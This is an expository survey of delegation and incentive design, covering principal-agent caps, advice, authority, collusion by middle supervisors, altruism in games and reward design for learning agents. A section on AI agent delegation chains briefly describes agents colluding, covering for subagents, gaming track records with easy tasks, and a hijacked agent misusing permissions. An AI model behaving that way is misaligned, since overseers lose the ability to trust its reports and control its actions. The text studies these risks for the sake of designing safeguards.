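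Head office also has to know how biased Ben is. If it sets the cap at 0.7, which suits a bias of 0.3, and his bias is really 0.1, its loss rises from 0.0087 to 0.0153. If it sets the cap at 0.9 and his bias is really 0.3, its loss rises from 0.054 to 0.063, so underestimating his bias adds more to the loss here than overestimating it. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) studies a supervisor who doesn't know how likely each state is and knows only the largest bias the subordinate could have. The best rule varies the subordinate's discretion at random and is designed for the largest possible bias, which also protects the supervisor against every smaller one.

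### What caring changes

Head office has so far cared only about getting the investment right. Suppose it also gives Ben's loss a weight of k. What follows is a derivation from the example, not a result from the delegation literature. Head office now wants to minimise

(y − t)² + k(y − t − b)²,

so its ideal investment moves from t to t + kb/(1 + k). The gap between its ideal and Ben's shrinks from b to b/(1 + k), and the best cap rises to 1 − b(1 − k)/(1 + k). The table shows the results for a bias of 0.1.

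| Weight on Ben's loss | Head office's ideal | Ben's ideal | Best cap | Average squared distance from head office's ideal | Average squared distance from t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | t | t + 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.0087 | 0.0087 |
| 1 | t + 0.05 | t + 0.1 | 1 | 0.0023 | 0.0093 |
| 4 | t + 0.08 | t + 0.1 | 1.06 | 0.0004 | 0.0099 |

The more head office cares, the closer its goal moves to Ben's. Ben's own goal stays the same, so he still overinvests by 0.1 whenever he is free to. In Becker's family, the head's gifts gave the children a reason to behave differently, but Ben receives no gifts.

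This is harmless if only Ben and head office are affected, since his satisfaction is then part of the joint objective. But if customers or shareholders need the investment to be close to t, the more head office cares about Ben, the worse it serves them. They would gain if Ben cared about head office instead. If he gave head office's loss the same weight as his own, he would choose t + 0.05 without any cap, and the average squared distance from t would be 0.0025.

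### Asking for advice instead

A cap works only if head office lets Ben's choice stand. When he invests 0.4, head office can work out that t is 0.3 and would like to cut the investment. *Relational Delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2004) describes delegated decision rights, in other economists' words, as "loaned, not owned". If Ben expects head office to overrule him, his choice becomes advice, and he has a reason to exaggerate.

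Crawford and Sobel showed in 1982 that advice from a biased expert has to be vague to be believable. With a bias of 0.1, Ben can credibly tell head office only whether t is above or below 0.3. Head office then invests 0.65 if it is above and 0.15 if it is below, the midpoints of the two ranges. If t is exactly 0.3, Ben would like head office to invest 0.4, equally far from both amounts, so he has no reason to lie. A finer report wouldn't be credible because he would overstate t.

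| | Average loss if b = 0.1 | Average loss if b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| head office decides alone | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| head office asks for advice | 0.031 | 0.083 |
| Ben chooses freely | 0.010 | 0.090 |
| Ben chooses up to a cap of 1 − b | 0.0087 | 0.054 |

With a bias of 0.3, Ben would always say that t was high, so head office would learn nothing. In this example, full freedom beats advice whenever the advice contains any information. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) concludes more generally that a supervisor should hand over control instead of asking for advice, unless the conflict of interest is large relative to her own uncertainty. Keeping a veto usually makes her worse off too, unless the conflict is extreme.

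Dessein assumes that the expert speaks directly to the supervisor. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* considers a junior official whose advice reaches a minister through a senior one with the opposite bias. The senior official blurs the junior's messages in a way that makes the junior more willing to be truthful, so the minister may do better by listening than by delegating.

A supervisor who can't commit to accepting her subordinates' recommendations may still earn a reputation for accepting them. In Alonso and Matouschek's model, a long-lived principal works with a series of employees, each for one period. If she overrules a recommendation she had implicitly promised to accept, later employees go back to giving vague advice. A patient principal therefore has a reason to keep her promise. When the employees' bias is small, her best promise for almost all common distributions is to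 accept recommendations up to a threshold and decide for herself above it. Many firms handle investment this way, with division managers deciding on small projects and their superiors deciding on large ones.

### Formal and real authority

Ben already knew t, but subordinates often have to gather information first, and they may not bother if someone else will make the decision. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A manager who knows little about a proposal will usually approve it rather than risk picking something worse. Whoever made the proposal then has real authority without formal authority.

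Suppose Ana and her manager are looking for a project. The manager's favourite is worth 10 to the manager and 5 to Ana. Ana's favourite is worth 10 to her. The manager has a 50% chance of finding out what the projects are worth. Ana finds out with probability e, and the effort this takes lowers her payoff by 5e². Neither would pick a project they knew nothing about.

If the manager has formal authority, Ana gets her way only when the manager is uninformed, so she sets e at 0.5. If Ana has formal authority, nobody can overrule her, so she sets e at 0.75. The manager's expected payoff depends on how good Ana's favourite is for the manager.

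| Who decides | Chance that Ana is informed | Manager's payoff if Ana's favourite is worth 9 to the manager | Manager's payoff if it is worth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the manager | 0.5 | 7.25 | 6.25 |
| Ana | 0.75 | 8 | 5 |

Ana's extra effort is worth more to the manager than the lost control when their interests are close, but not when they are further apart.

A manager who keeps formal authority may gain from being too busy to use it often. If other work cut the manager's chance of being informed from 0.5 to 0.2, Ana would raise her own chance to 0.8. When her favourite is worth 9 to the manager, the manager's payoff would rise from 7.25 to 7.76. Aghion and Tirole conclude that, in a sense, the best-run organisations are always overloaded.

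A benevolent manager may have less reason to delegate. Suppose the manager's favourite project were worth 9 to Ana instead of 5. If she were in charge, she would lose little by leaving the search to the manager, so she would lower e to 0.55. The manager would get 7.2 by delegating, slightly less than the 7.25 from keeping control. Aghion and Tirole find more generally that the case for centralising choices is stronger the more a subordinate can trust the supervisor to make them.

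When interests diverge, a subordinate who might be overruled has a reason to keep the manager ignorant, while one with formal authority always benefits from a better-informed manager, because the manager can only make suggestions. Aghion and Tirole also describe a compromise in which the subordinate can start a project without approval and the manager can stop it later at some cost. The manager then intervenes only when a lot is at stake, which preserves some of the subordinate's initiative.

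Ball and Gao show that a supervisor can encourage effort by restricting choice as well as by widening it. Suppose Ben has to work to discover t. If he fails, he will invest 0.6, which is his best guess of t plus his bias. Head office could forbid everything between 0.5 and 0.7. Failure would then leave Ben a further 0.01 worse off, because he would have to invest 0.5 or 0.7 instead. If he chose 0.5, he would invest exactly what head office would have chosen. When he discovers t, the forbidden range leaves head office less than 0.001 worse off on average.

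This trick hurts head office less when the subordinate is biased. An unbiased Ben who learned nothing would invest 0.5, and forbidding everything within 0.1 of that would hurt head office as much as it hurt him. Ball and Gao find that a supervisor would therefore prefer a slightly biased subordinate to an unbiased one when the effort required to learn falls within a certain range.

### Supervisors in the middle

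A supervisor with many subordinates may need other supervisors to watch them. Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, explains why these other supervisors may not report what they see. In his example, a worker makes pieces for a firm, and some of the pieces are faulty. An engineer inspects a sample and reports to the owner, who can't judge the quality herself.

If the engineer and the worker can't make secret deals, the owner can solve the problem cheaply. She pays the engineer a fixed wage, so he has nothing to gain by lying, and cuts the worker's pay when the engineer reports faults. But if they can make secret deals and a bad report would cost the worker 10, the worker can offer the engineer 4 to keep quiet. The engineer then gains 4 and the worker saves 6.

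The owner could try paying the engineer 10 for every bad report. The engineer and the worker together would then lose nothing when the work was bad, because the engineer could secretly pass the 10 back to the worker. With a smaller bonus, they would still gain by hiding faults, and with a larger one they would gain by inventing them. In this example, no bonus makes the engineer useful, so the owner wouldn't hire one.

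Most supervisors are better placed than this owner. If she later learns something about the true quality, she can make the engineer's pay depend on it. If the final result is money and the engineer doesn't mind risk, collusion costs her nothing, because she can take a fixed sum and let him keep the rest. Kessler (2000), in *On Monitoring and Collusion in Hierarchies*, finds that collusion also costs nothing extra when the middle supervisor monitors effort and reports hard information (evidence the owner can verify).

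Bribes needn't be money. Tirole cites the sociologist Michel Crozier's studies of a French accounting agency and the state tobacco monopoly, where it was very hard to get information about the shops from foremen, who mostly sided with the employees. Tirole argues that long relationships make such deals easier to enforce, which may be why organisations use outside consultants and move civil servants between posts. Organisations may also rely on impersonal rules because they can't trust middle managers with discretion.

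The foremen's behaviour suggests a problem with putting benevolent supervisors in the middle of a hierarchy, which is that caring about their subordinates can make them less aligned with the owner above them. An engineer on a fixed wage who cares about the worker needs no bribe to hide the faults, since hiding them saves the worker 10 and costs the engineer nothing.

### Delegation between AI agents

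Designers of AI agent systems have begun to propose limits much like Ben's cap. In *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), an owner gives an agent a digital credential to trade up to $50,000 between two set times. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) argues that it is easier to restrict which resources an agent can reach than to restrict everything it might do. It proposes letting owners make permission depend on circumstances, such as the region where the agent is working, or on approval from several people.

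An agent may also hand part of its task to another agent, which may do the same, and small biases can then add up. If each of three agents adds 0.1 to what it thinks the one before it wanted, the final action is 0.3 too high. The average loss is then 0.09, which is worse than the 0.083 from deciding with no information. If the first supervisor anticipates this and caps every agent in the chain at 0.7, the average loss falls to 0.054.

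Several designs try to ensure that limits survive in this way. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) models delegation as a network of links and requires the authority passed along each link to stay within the delegator's own. *Overlaying Governance* adds a maximum chain length and has the system check the whole chain whenever an agent tries to act. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, would have each agent pass on only the permissions that the next one needs for its part of the task, which would limit the damage a hijacked agent at the end of the chain could do.

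Tomašev and colleagues also want discretion to vary with the agent and the task. Agents with a poor record would face spending caps and mandatory oversight, while those with a good record would work with little intervention. An agent could build up a misleading record by accepting only easy tasks, so they suggest credentials for particular skills instead of one overall score. Tasks that can't be undone, such as deleting a database, would need tighter control than tasks like drafting an email. They also recommend splitting a task until someone can check each part. Like a spending cap, this limits the subordinate's freedom, but it also helps the supervisor understand the work.

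When a chain of delegation fails, it may be unclear who is responsible. *RAILS* (2026) proposes that an agent's permanent record should reflect both the quality of its own work and whom it delegated to, on what terms. Tomašev and colleagues would make each agent answer to the one above it for everything it passed on. If A delegates to B and B to C, B checks C's work and sends A a signed report. At certain points in a long chain, an agent would have to either accept full liability for everything further down or stop and ask the human for fresh authority.

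B is in the same position as Tirole's engineer. A signature proves that B wrote the report, but B could still be covering for C. Liability gives B a reason not to, as long as the fault is eventually discovered and B has something to lose. Tomašev and colleagues would have agents put up money before they start, and have a third party certify B's checking methods. They propose this as a framework and don't test whether agents would behave better under it.

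The human at the top may have only formal authority. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people who receive too many requests for approval may start to accept them without looking, and that a person with no real control may be there only to take the blame. Overload helped Ana's manager because Ana's favourite project was nearly as good for the manager as the manager's own. A person who approves work without checking it can't count on a similar result when the agents have quite different aims. Tomašev and colleagues suggest allowing routine steps to proceed and requiring a justification when a task is uncertain or unusual.

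The law hasn't settled whom a subagent should answer to. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) asks whether a subagent should disclose what it knows only to the agent that appointed it or also to the human who appointed that agent, and what it should do if the human's and the appointing agent's interests conflict. The human may know far less about the subagent than the appointing agent does. If the subagent reports only to that agent, the human has no independent way to catch the two agents colluding.

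## How close to the joint optimum does partial alignment bring a group?

In the delegation example, Ben would have overinvested less if he had cared about head office. A supervisor can sometimes make agents care about the group, for instance by paying each of them partly out of the group's total. Game theorists have worked out how much agents must care to reach the joint optimum, and have found cases in which caring a little leaves a group worse off than not caring at all.

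### How much care is enough?

Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, add a share α of the group's total to each agent's own payoff. Agent i then maximises

uᵢ + αW,

where W is the sum of everyone's payoffs. The selfishness level is the smallest α that makes a first best an equilibrium.

In one prisoner's dilemma, two agents get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. An agent who defects from mutual cooperation gains 1 but lowers the total from 4 to 3. Defecting therefore brings no benefit if α is at least 1, so the selfishness level is 1. When α is exactly 1, mutual defection is also an equilibrium, but any larger α removes it.

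In general, the selfishness level is the largest ratio of an agent's gain to the group's loss among the changes that would tempt an agent away from the first best. If there are several first bests, it is the lowest figure that any of them gives. In the kitchen, a cook who leaves a mess gains 2 and the other cook loses 3, so the total falls by 1 and the selfishness level is 2. With α at 2, Ana's own payoff counts three times in her objective and Ben's counts twice. His payoff then has two thirds the weight of hers, which is the point at which she becomes willing to clean for his sake.

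Larger groups can need less care or more. Each extra cook is another person who benefits from a clean kitchen. If there were ten cooks and each one's cleaning were worth 3 to every other cook, leaving a mess would lower the group's total payoff by 25 and the selfishness level would fall to 0.08. In the public goods game in which the experimenter doubles the group account, each extra player reduces the contributor's share of the return. A player who keeps a euro costs the group 1 euro in either case, but gains 33 cents with three players and 80 cents with ten, so the level rises from a third to 0.8.

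A supervisor doesn't need extra money to provide these shares. In the prisoner's dilemma, she could let each agent keep two thirds of its payoff and give the other third to its partner. If its partner cooperates, an agent then receives 2 whether it cooperates or defects. As α grows, this arrangement approaches the even split of the total that the kitchen manager imposed at closing time.

### When no finite share is enough

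Some groups never quite reach the first best, however large α is. Suppose two herders share a pasture, and each chooses what fraction of it to use. A herder who uses a fraction s gets s multiplied by the fraction that neither uses. The total is highest, at 0.25, when they use half the pasture between them. If each uses a quarter and one then uses an extra d, that herder gains d/4 − d² and the total falls by d².

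| Extra use | Herder's gain | Fall in the total | Share α needed to prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.015 | 0.01 | 1.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.0024 | 0.0001 | 24 |
| 0.001 | 0.000249 | 0.000001 | 249 |

Near the joint optimum, a small amount of overuse by one herder barely lowers the group's total payoff. As the overuse gets smaller, the herder's gain shrinks much more slowly than the group's loss. For any finite α, some small amount of overuse is therefore still worthwhile for the herder, and Apt and Schäfer conclude that the selfishness level is infinite. They find the same for firms that choose how much to produce or what price to charge, when the total is the firms' joint profit. For example, two shops charging the most profitable price split the market, but either could win all of it by charging a penny less, which would barely change their joint profit.

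A group with an infinite selfishness level, such as the herders, can still come close to the joint optimum. When the herders are entirely selfish, each uses a third of the pasture and together they achieve 89 per cent of the best total. With α at 1, each uses two sevenths and they achieve 98 per cent. With α at 10, they achieve more than 99.9 per cent. The cooks have a selfishness level of only 2, but they achieve 80 per cent when entirely selfish. The selfishness level measures how hard it is to get a group all the way to the joint optimum, not how far from it the group starts.

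Restricting the herders' choices would also help. If they could add animals only in blocks that use a twentieth of the pasture, the smallest possible overuse would harm the group enough to bring the selfishness level down to 4. An even split of the proceeds would work without any restriction.

### The worst equilibrium

Adding a share of the group's total to each agent's payoff may make the joint optimum an equilibrium but leave worse equilibria in place. The two drivers who have to meet at a depot have a selfishness level of zero, because meeting at the northern depot for 10 each is already an equilibrium. They can still get stuck at the southern one with 6 each. Adding a share of the total doesn't remove that equilibrium, because it multiplies every payoff by the same amount.

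The price of anarchy measures this danger by comparing the worst equilibrium with the joint optimum. For the drivers it is 10/6, or about 1.67, however much they care about each other. The price of stability compares the best equilibrium with the joint optimum, and for the drivers it is 1.

Coordination can fail even when every agent's only goal is the group's total. Suppose two drones photograph two sites, and a photograph of either site is worth 1. Drone A can reach both sites, but drone B can reach only the northern one. If A photographs the north and B stays on the ground, the total is 1 out of a possible 2. Neither drone can raise the total by changing its own choice alone, because B would only photograph the north again, and if A went south, the north would go uncovered. *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2011) uses an example of this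 form in studying a broad class of problems with diminishing returns. It shows that the worst equilibrium can be only half as good as the optimum, whether the agents are selfish, altruistic or anything in between.

In other problems, altruism makes the worst case worse. The table gives the price of anarchy for agents that care only about their own costs or payoffs, agents that weigh their own and the total equally, and agents that care only about the total.

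| Type of problem | Only their own | Half and half | Only the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| agents choose routes, and delay on each road rises in a straight line with traffic | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3 |
| ten agents choose facilities and split the cost of each one among its users | 10 | 20 | no limit |
| agents cover sites, with diminishing returns | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| agents with the same options each pick one machine, which slows in a straight line as more use it | 1.33 | 1.14 | 1 |

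Shared costs show most clearly how altruism can do harm. Suppose ten offices split the cost of a printer that rents for 20 a month, so each pays 2, and another printer is available for 1. A selfish office would switch, because renting the cheaper printer alone would cost it 1 instead of 2. But the group would then be paying for both printers, and its total cost would rise from 20 to 21. An office that weighs its own cost and the group's total equally has no reason to switch, because the group's extra cost of 1 cancels its own saving of 1. Concern for the others therefore keeps every office on the expensive printer, although they would pay only 1 in total if they all switched together.

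Altruism improves the best equilibrium in these cases but worsens the worst one. For ten agents sharing costs, Chen and colleagues show that the best equilibrium costs at most 2.93 times as much as the joint optimum if the agents are selfish, 1.96 times as much if they give equal weight to their own cost and the total, and no more than the optimum if they care only about the total. A supervisor who can tell agents which equilibrium to expect therefore has more to gain from altruism than one who leaves them to find an equilibrium themselves.

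These figures are worst cases, and many groups will do much better. They also assume that agents care about everyone. *On Linear Congestion Games with Altruistic Social Context* (Bilò, 2013) studies agents who choose routes and care about some of the others but not all. Even if no agent cares about another more than about itself, the price of anarchy rises to 17/3, or about 5.7. For example, an agent may crowd strangers to spare its friends. Rewarding agents for their own team's results could create the same selective care.

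Too much concern for others can also be harmful. Bilò reports a result by Caragiannis and colleagues for the machines in the table's last row. Every equilibrium is a first best if agents value others' time exactly as much as their own. But if they put more than 70 per cent of the weight on others, the worst case is worse than with selfish agents.

### Mixing altruists with egoists

A supervisor may be able to align only some of the agents. *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Brown, 2020) considers altruistic self-driving cars that share the roads with selfish commuters. Each altruistic car chooses the route that adds least to total travel time, counting its own delay and the delay it causes others.

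Suppose 100 cars have to cross a town by one of three roads. The first road always takes 19 minutes and the third always takes 10. The second takes a fifth of a minute for every car on it, so when 50 cars use it, each takes 10 minutes. Fifty of the cars start from a district with no access to the third road, and the other fifty can use any road.

| Drivers | First road | Second road | Third road | Average journey |
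|---|---|---|---|---|
| all selfish | 0 cars | 50 cars | 50 cars | 10 minutes |
| the 50 from the district are altruistic | 50 cars | 50 cars | 0 cars | 14.5 minutes |
| all altruistic | 3 cars | 47 cars | 50 cars | 9.99 minutes |

When everyone is selfish, the drivers from the district take the second road and the others take the third. With 50 cars on the second road, each driver spends 10 minutes on it and adds a combined 10 minutes to the others' journeys. If the drivers from the district are altruistic, they count both their own time and the delay to others, about 20 minutes in total, so they move to the first road, which takes only 19. Selfish drivers from the third road then fill the second road again. As a result, the altruists' journeys take 19 minutes instead of 10, and no one else's journey is shorter.

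In Brown's version, the slow road takes twice as long as the third, and the mixed group's travel time is 1.5 times that of an all-selfish group. This is the worst possible result for a wide class of networks where delay rises linearly with traffic, and it occurs when half of the traffic is altruistic. If a tenth or nine tenths were altruistic, the increase would be at most 10 per cent. Entirely selfish traffic on such roads never takes more than 1.33 times as long as the joint optimum. The harm grows when delay rises more steeply with traffic. If delay rises with the fourth power of traffic, a half-altruistic group can take three times as long as a selfish one.

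The example depends on the two groups having different options. If the roads run side by side and every car can use any of them, adding altruists never makes the total worse. More complicated networks can produce the harm even when every car has the same choice of routes. A supervisor who can align only some agents should therefore find out how the rest will respond to the capacity that the aligned ones leave free.

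### Giving each agent credit for its own effect

Engineers who program agents can choose the agents' goals instead of adding to goals they already have. Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, point out that this removes the need for auctions and other ways to get honest reports. The designer has to find a private goal for each agent such that the total is high when every agent pursues its own goal.

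The obvious choice is to give every agent the total as its goal. But an agent that learns by trial and error may then have trouble telling whether its own action helped, because the total also moves with everything the others do. Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, propose giving agent i the difference

Dᵢ = W(*a*) − W(*a* without i),

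which is the total minus what it would be if agent i were removed and the others' actions stayed the same. They call it the "wonderful life" utility, after the film in which a man sees the world as if he had never been born. As with the fees in Groves's scheme, agent i can't affect the second term, so anything it does changes Dᵢ by exactly as much as it changes W.

A test of the idea used 168 simulated agents that each picked one night a week to visit a bar. A night with x visitors was worth x·e^(−x/6), which peaks at six visitors and falls towards zero as the bar gets crowded. Each agent kept an estimate of its reward for each of the seven nights, updated it every week and usually picked a night with a high estimate.

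The researchers first split each night's value equally among its visitors. An agent then did best on the least crowded night, so the agents spread out evenly, with about 24 on each night. Every night was overcrowded, and the week's total in a typical run was 3.25 after 2,000 weeks. Rewarding every agent with the whole week's total raised it to 6.01. Rewarding them with the difference raised it to 13.05, because six agents came on each of six nights and the other 132 crowded into the seventh.

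That outcome is the best available to a supervisor who cares only about the total, though it looks odd. An agent on the crowded night does almost no harm there, but would lower the total by about 0.03 by moving to one of the good nights. A supervisor who also cared about how the 132 were doing would need a different W, and the difference would have to be calculated from that W.

Agents rewarded with the total eventually learned to do as well as those rewarded with the difference, but they needed 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long. In a version where only one night had any value, agents rewarded with the total took five times as long. The difference was also easier to supply, since an agent only needed to know how many others had come on the night it attended.

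### Goals that differ from the group's

The difference helps agents learn, but it has the same equilibria as the total. Drone B's difference for photographing the north a second time is zero, so the two drones can still get stuck. *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation* (Paccagnan, Chandan and Marden, 2018) shows that a designer can get a better guarantee by giving agents goals that don't match the system's.

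In a covering problem, each agent chooses which sites to cover, and a site's value counts once however many agents cover it. The designer sets a rule for what fraction of a site's value to credit to each agent there. The rule's guarantee is the share of the best possible total that even the worst equilibrium achieves, whatever the sites, their values and the agents' options.

| Agents at the site | Difference | Equal shares | Designed goal |
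|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.418 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.254 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.180 |
| Guarantee | 50% | 50% | 63% |

With the designed goal, drone B gets 0.418 for photographing the north even though A is already there. B's photo adds nothing to the total, but it lowers A's credit from 1 to 0.418. A can get 1 by going south, so it leaves, and the drones cover both sites. Rewarding B for a redundant photo therefore gets the group out of an arrangement in which two perfectly aligned drones would stay stuck.

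Equal shares would also have moved A, but they can attract too many agents to valuable sites. Suppose both drones can reach both sites, and the north is worth 2.1 while the south is worth 1. With equal shares, each drone gets 1.05 if both go north, so both do, and the south is left uncovered. With the designed goal, each would get only 0.88 if both went north, so one goes south. The designed credit is enough to draw an idle agent to an occupied site, but it is less likely than an equal share to draw an agent away from a site that no other agent covers.

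Drones following the designed goal can still fall short of the joint optimum. If the north were worth 2.5, each drone would get 1.045 there and both would stay, so together they would achieve 2.5 out of a possible 3.5. The guarantee of 63 per cent, or 1 − 1/e, covers the worst such case with any number of agents.

The best credits are those that make the worst case as good as possible, so Paccagnan and colleagues had to search every possible problem for the worst one. They showed that they needed to consider only problems in which each agent has two options, its choice in a bad equilibrium and its choice in the first best. They could then describe each site by just its value and how many agents choose it in the equilibrium, in the first best or in both. This turns the search into a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. A second linear program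 finds the best credits. The designer needs to know the maximum number of agents and how a site's value depends on the number of agents there, but not what the sites are or which ones each agent can reach.

For the general class of problems with diminishing returns, Paccagnan and Marden (2018), in the second part of *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation*, note that no algorithm with a manageable running time can guarantee more than this 63 per cent in every case. A central planner with limited computing time would therefore face the same limit as a system whose designer chooses every agent's goal. The agents can also reach an equilibrium by simply taking turns to pick whatever is best for them until nobody wants to change.

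Equal shares are the only credits that always add up to the site's value. Two drones with the designed goal get 0.836 between them for a site worth 1. The shortfall doesn't matter if the credits are only numbers in a program, but a supervisor who paid them in money would have to commit to keeping the rest, as the outsider does in Holmstrom's model of teams.

### Agents that can't see each other

The designed goals require every agent to know how many others are at each site. *Optimal Utility Design with Arbitrary Information Networks* (Singh, Wesley and Brown, 2025) extends the method to agents that see only some of the others. In covering problems with 15 agents, one "blind" agent, which sees only its own choice, lowers the best possible guarantee to 50 per cent. Two blind agents lower it to a third, and four to a fifth. Once any agent is blind, the difference does as well as any other goal.

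If all 15 agents are blind, the guarantee is one fifteenth of the joint optimum. Suppose every site is worth the same, and each agent can choose between one site that all 15 can reach and another that only it can reach. A blind agent has no reason to prefer either, so all 15 might choose the common site and cover one site instead of 15. No private goal can fix this, because a blind agent can't respond to others choosing the same site if it doesn't know about them.

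Losing contact with other agents matters less when extra agents at a site still add value. Singh and colleagues ran a second test in which a site's value grew with the square root of the number of agents there. They kept the goals designed for agents with full information and cut off communication for some or all of them. The guarantee stayed close to the best that any goals could have achieved, even goals chosen with advance knowledge of which agents would lose contact. For such problems, a designer who can't predict failures could reasonably plan as if there will be none. But the guarantees apply only if the agents reach an equilibrium in which each settles on a definite choice, and such an equilibrium may not exist for some patterns of who sees whom.

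## Can a supervisor learn the right incentives for agents that are also learning?

Paccagnan and colleagues calculated the drones' goals before the drones made any choices. A supervisor can do that only if it knows how the agents' choices combine. Otherwise it can start with a guess at the right rewards and adjust them, but the agents will be adjusting their behaviour at the same time.

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and gradually shifts towards the actions that bring more reward. Its policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Multi-agent reinforcement learning puts several such programs in one environment, where each program's reward also depends on the others' actions. Without intervention, the programs often learn to defect in social dilemmas, which are situations like the prisoner's dilemma where everyone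 does better if all cooperate but each has some reason not to.

The supervisor's problem then has two levels. On the lower level, the agents adapt to the current rewards. On the upper level, the supervisor changes the rewards to improve what the agents do once they have adapted. A new reward affects the total that the supervisor cares about only by changing what the agents learn next, so the supervisor has to predict their learning.

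### A planner that looks one step ahead

*Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor, 2018) describes a planning agent that learns which incentives to give two other learners. The two learners play a game thousands of times. After seeing their moves, the planner raises or lowers each learner's reward. Its objective is to maximise the total reward from the game itself, not counting these adjustments.

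In their prisoner's dilemma, the learners get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Whatever the other learner does, cooperating lowers a learner's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 3, so the total rises by 2.

Each learner has a single parameter θᵢ, and the higher it is, the more likely the learner is to cooperate. After each round, the learner moves θᵢ in whichever direction raises its own expected reward:

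Δθᵢ = ηᵢ ∇ᵢ(Vᵢ + Vᵢᵖ).

Here Vᵢ is what learner i expects from the game, Vᵢᵖ is what it expects from the planner, ηᵢ is the size of its steps, and ∇ᵢ is the slope with respect to θᵢ. The planner predicts this step and changes its own parameters θₚ to raise the total V that will follow it:

Δθₚ = ηₚ Σ ηᵢ (∇ₚ∇ᵢVᵢᵖ) ∇ᵢV.

The sum covers both learners. For each, the bracket measures how far a change in the planner's payments would push it towards cooperating, and the last factor measures how much the total would rise if the learner cooperated more.

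Suppose the planner gives a learner a reward of r for each act of cooperation, starting with r at zero. The learners begin by cooperating a quarter of the time, so the expected total is 3. Raising r slightly leaves that total at 3, so a planner that looked only at the current total could not tell whether to raise r. But a higher r pushes each learner towards cooperating, and cooperating raises the total, so under the rule the planner increases r. Once r passes 1, it exceeds what a learner gives up by cooperating, and the learners begin to cooperate more often.

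Baumann and colleagues also tested two other games, which differ in why a player might defect. Players in chicken may defect out of greed, because they gain by defecting against someone who cooperates, while players in the stag hunt may defect out of fear, because they lose by cooperating with someone who defects. The prisoner's dilemma involves both greed and fear. The table shows averages over ten runs, each with 4,000 rounds per stage.

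| | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate, no planner | 0.004% | 3.7% | 0.004% |
| Both cooperate, with the planner | 98.7% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| Both cooperate, 4,000 rounds after the planner stops | 0.48% | 53.8% | 99.6% |
| Total reward at these three points (best is 6) | 2.0, 6.0, 2.6 | 5.4, 6.0, 5.7 | 2.0, 6.0, 6.0 |

### When the planner leaves

In the prisoner's dilemma, the learners went back to defecting once the planner stopped intervening, because defecting still gave each of them a higher payoff in the original game. Ana would likewise go back to leaving a mess if the manager no longer evened out the payoffs.

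The stag hunt already has a good equilibrium, and the learners only needed help to reach it. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets nothing and the defector gets 2. A learner therefore does better by cooperating only if its partner cooperates more than half the time. Both learners started out cooperating a quarter of the time, so each drifted towards defecting. The planner pushed them past one half, and from there the game's own payoffs kept them cooperating.

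Chicken is an intermediate case. Each player does best by doing the opposite of the other, and a defector and a cooperator together get 5.5, so the players lose little without a planner. After the planner stopped, one or both players drifted back towards defecting, and the results varied widely between runs.

A supervisor can therefore expect to withdraw safely if fear is the only problem, but not if the agents are also greedy. A supervisor that stays may not have to intervene much, though. In the prisoner's dilemma, the planner began by rewarding cooperation. Once both learners usually cooperated, penalising defection took less intervention than rewarding cooperation, and the planner's total rewards and penalties fell towards zero because the learners rarely defected.

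This planner could easily threaten fines because it had almost no reason to avoid imposing them. Its objective ignored the fines the learners paid, except for a very small penalty for making large payments of either kind. A supervisor who cared about what the learners had left after fines might want to let them off, like the parent who couldn't refuse a rescue.

Baumann and colleagues also tried a planner that could only move reward from one learner to the other. Mutual cooperation reached 91.4 per cent in the prisoner's dilemma and 98.9 per cent in chicken, but only 69.2 per cent in the stag hunt, where some runs evidently succeeded and others failed. They suggest that the best remedy in the stag hunt is to make mutual cooperation more attractive and mutual defection less attractive. A planner can't do this by only moving reward between two players who have made the same choice.

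### Contracts without a supervisor

Agents may be able to correct their incentives themselves. In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2023) let one agent propose a contract that moves reward between the agents depending on what they do. The contract takes effect only if every agent accepts it, and then binds them all.

In their prisoner's dilemma, each agent loses 1 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, it loses nothing and the other loses 3. Suppose the agents sign a contract under which a defector pays the other agent 1.5. If only one defects, each now loses 1.5, so cooperating is better whatever the other agent does. Both agents want to sign, because each will lose 1 instead of 2.

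Christoffersen and colleagues prove that if agents can propose any contract of this kind, every subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the highest possible total reward. An equilibrium is subgame-perfect if its strategies are still an equilibrium when play starts from any point in the game, so no agent relies on a threat it wouldn't carry out. This result is stronger than Groves's condition, which allows equilibria with lower total reward.

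In the proof, the proposer can't leave another agent with less than that agent would get by refusing to sign. The most the proposer can get is therefore the best possible total minus what the others would get without a contract. It can get this amount by proposing heavy fines for departing from the best joint plan and a fee for signing. In the example, the best total is −2 and the other agent would get −2 without a contract, so the proposer can charge a fee of 1, which leaves it with 0 and the other agent with −2. Because the proposer keeps whatever is left after the others get their no-contract amounts, it wants the total to be as large as possible.

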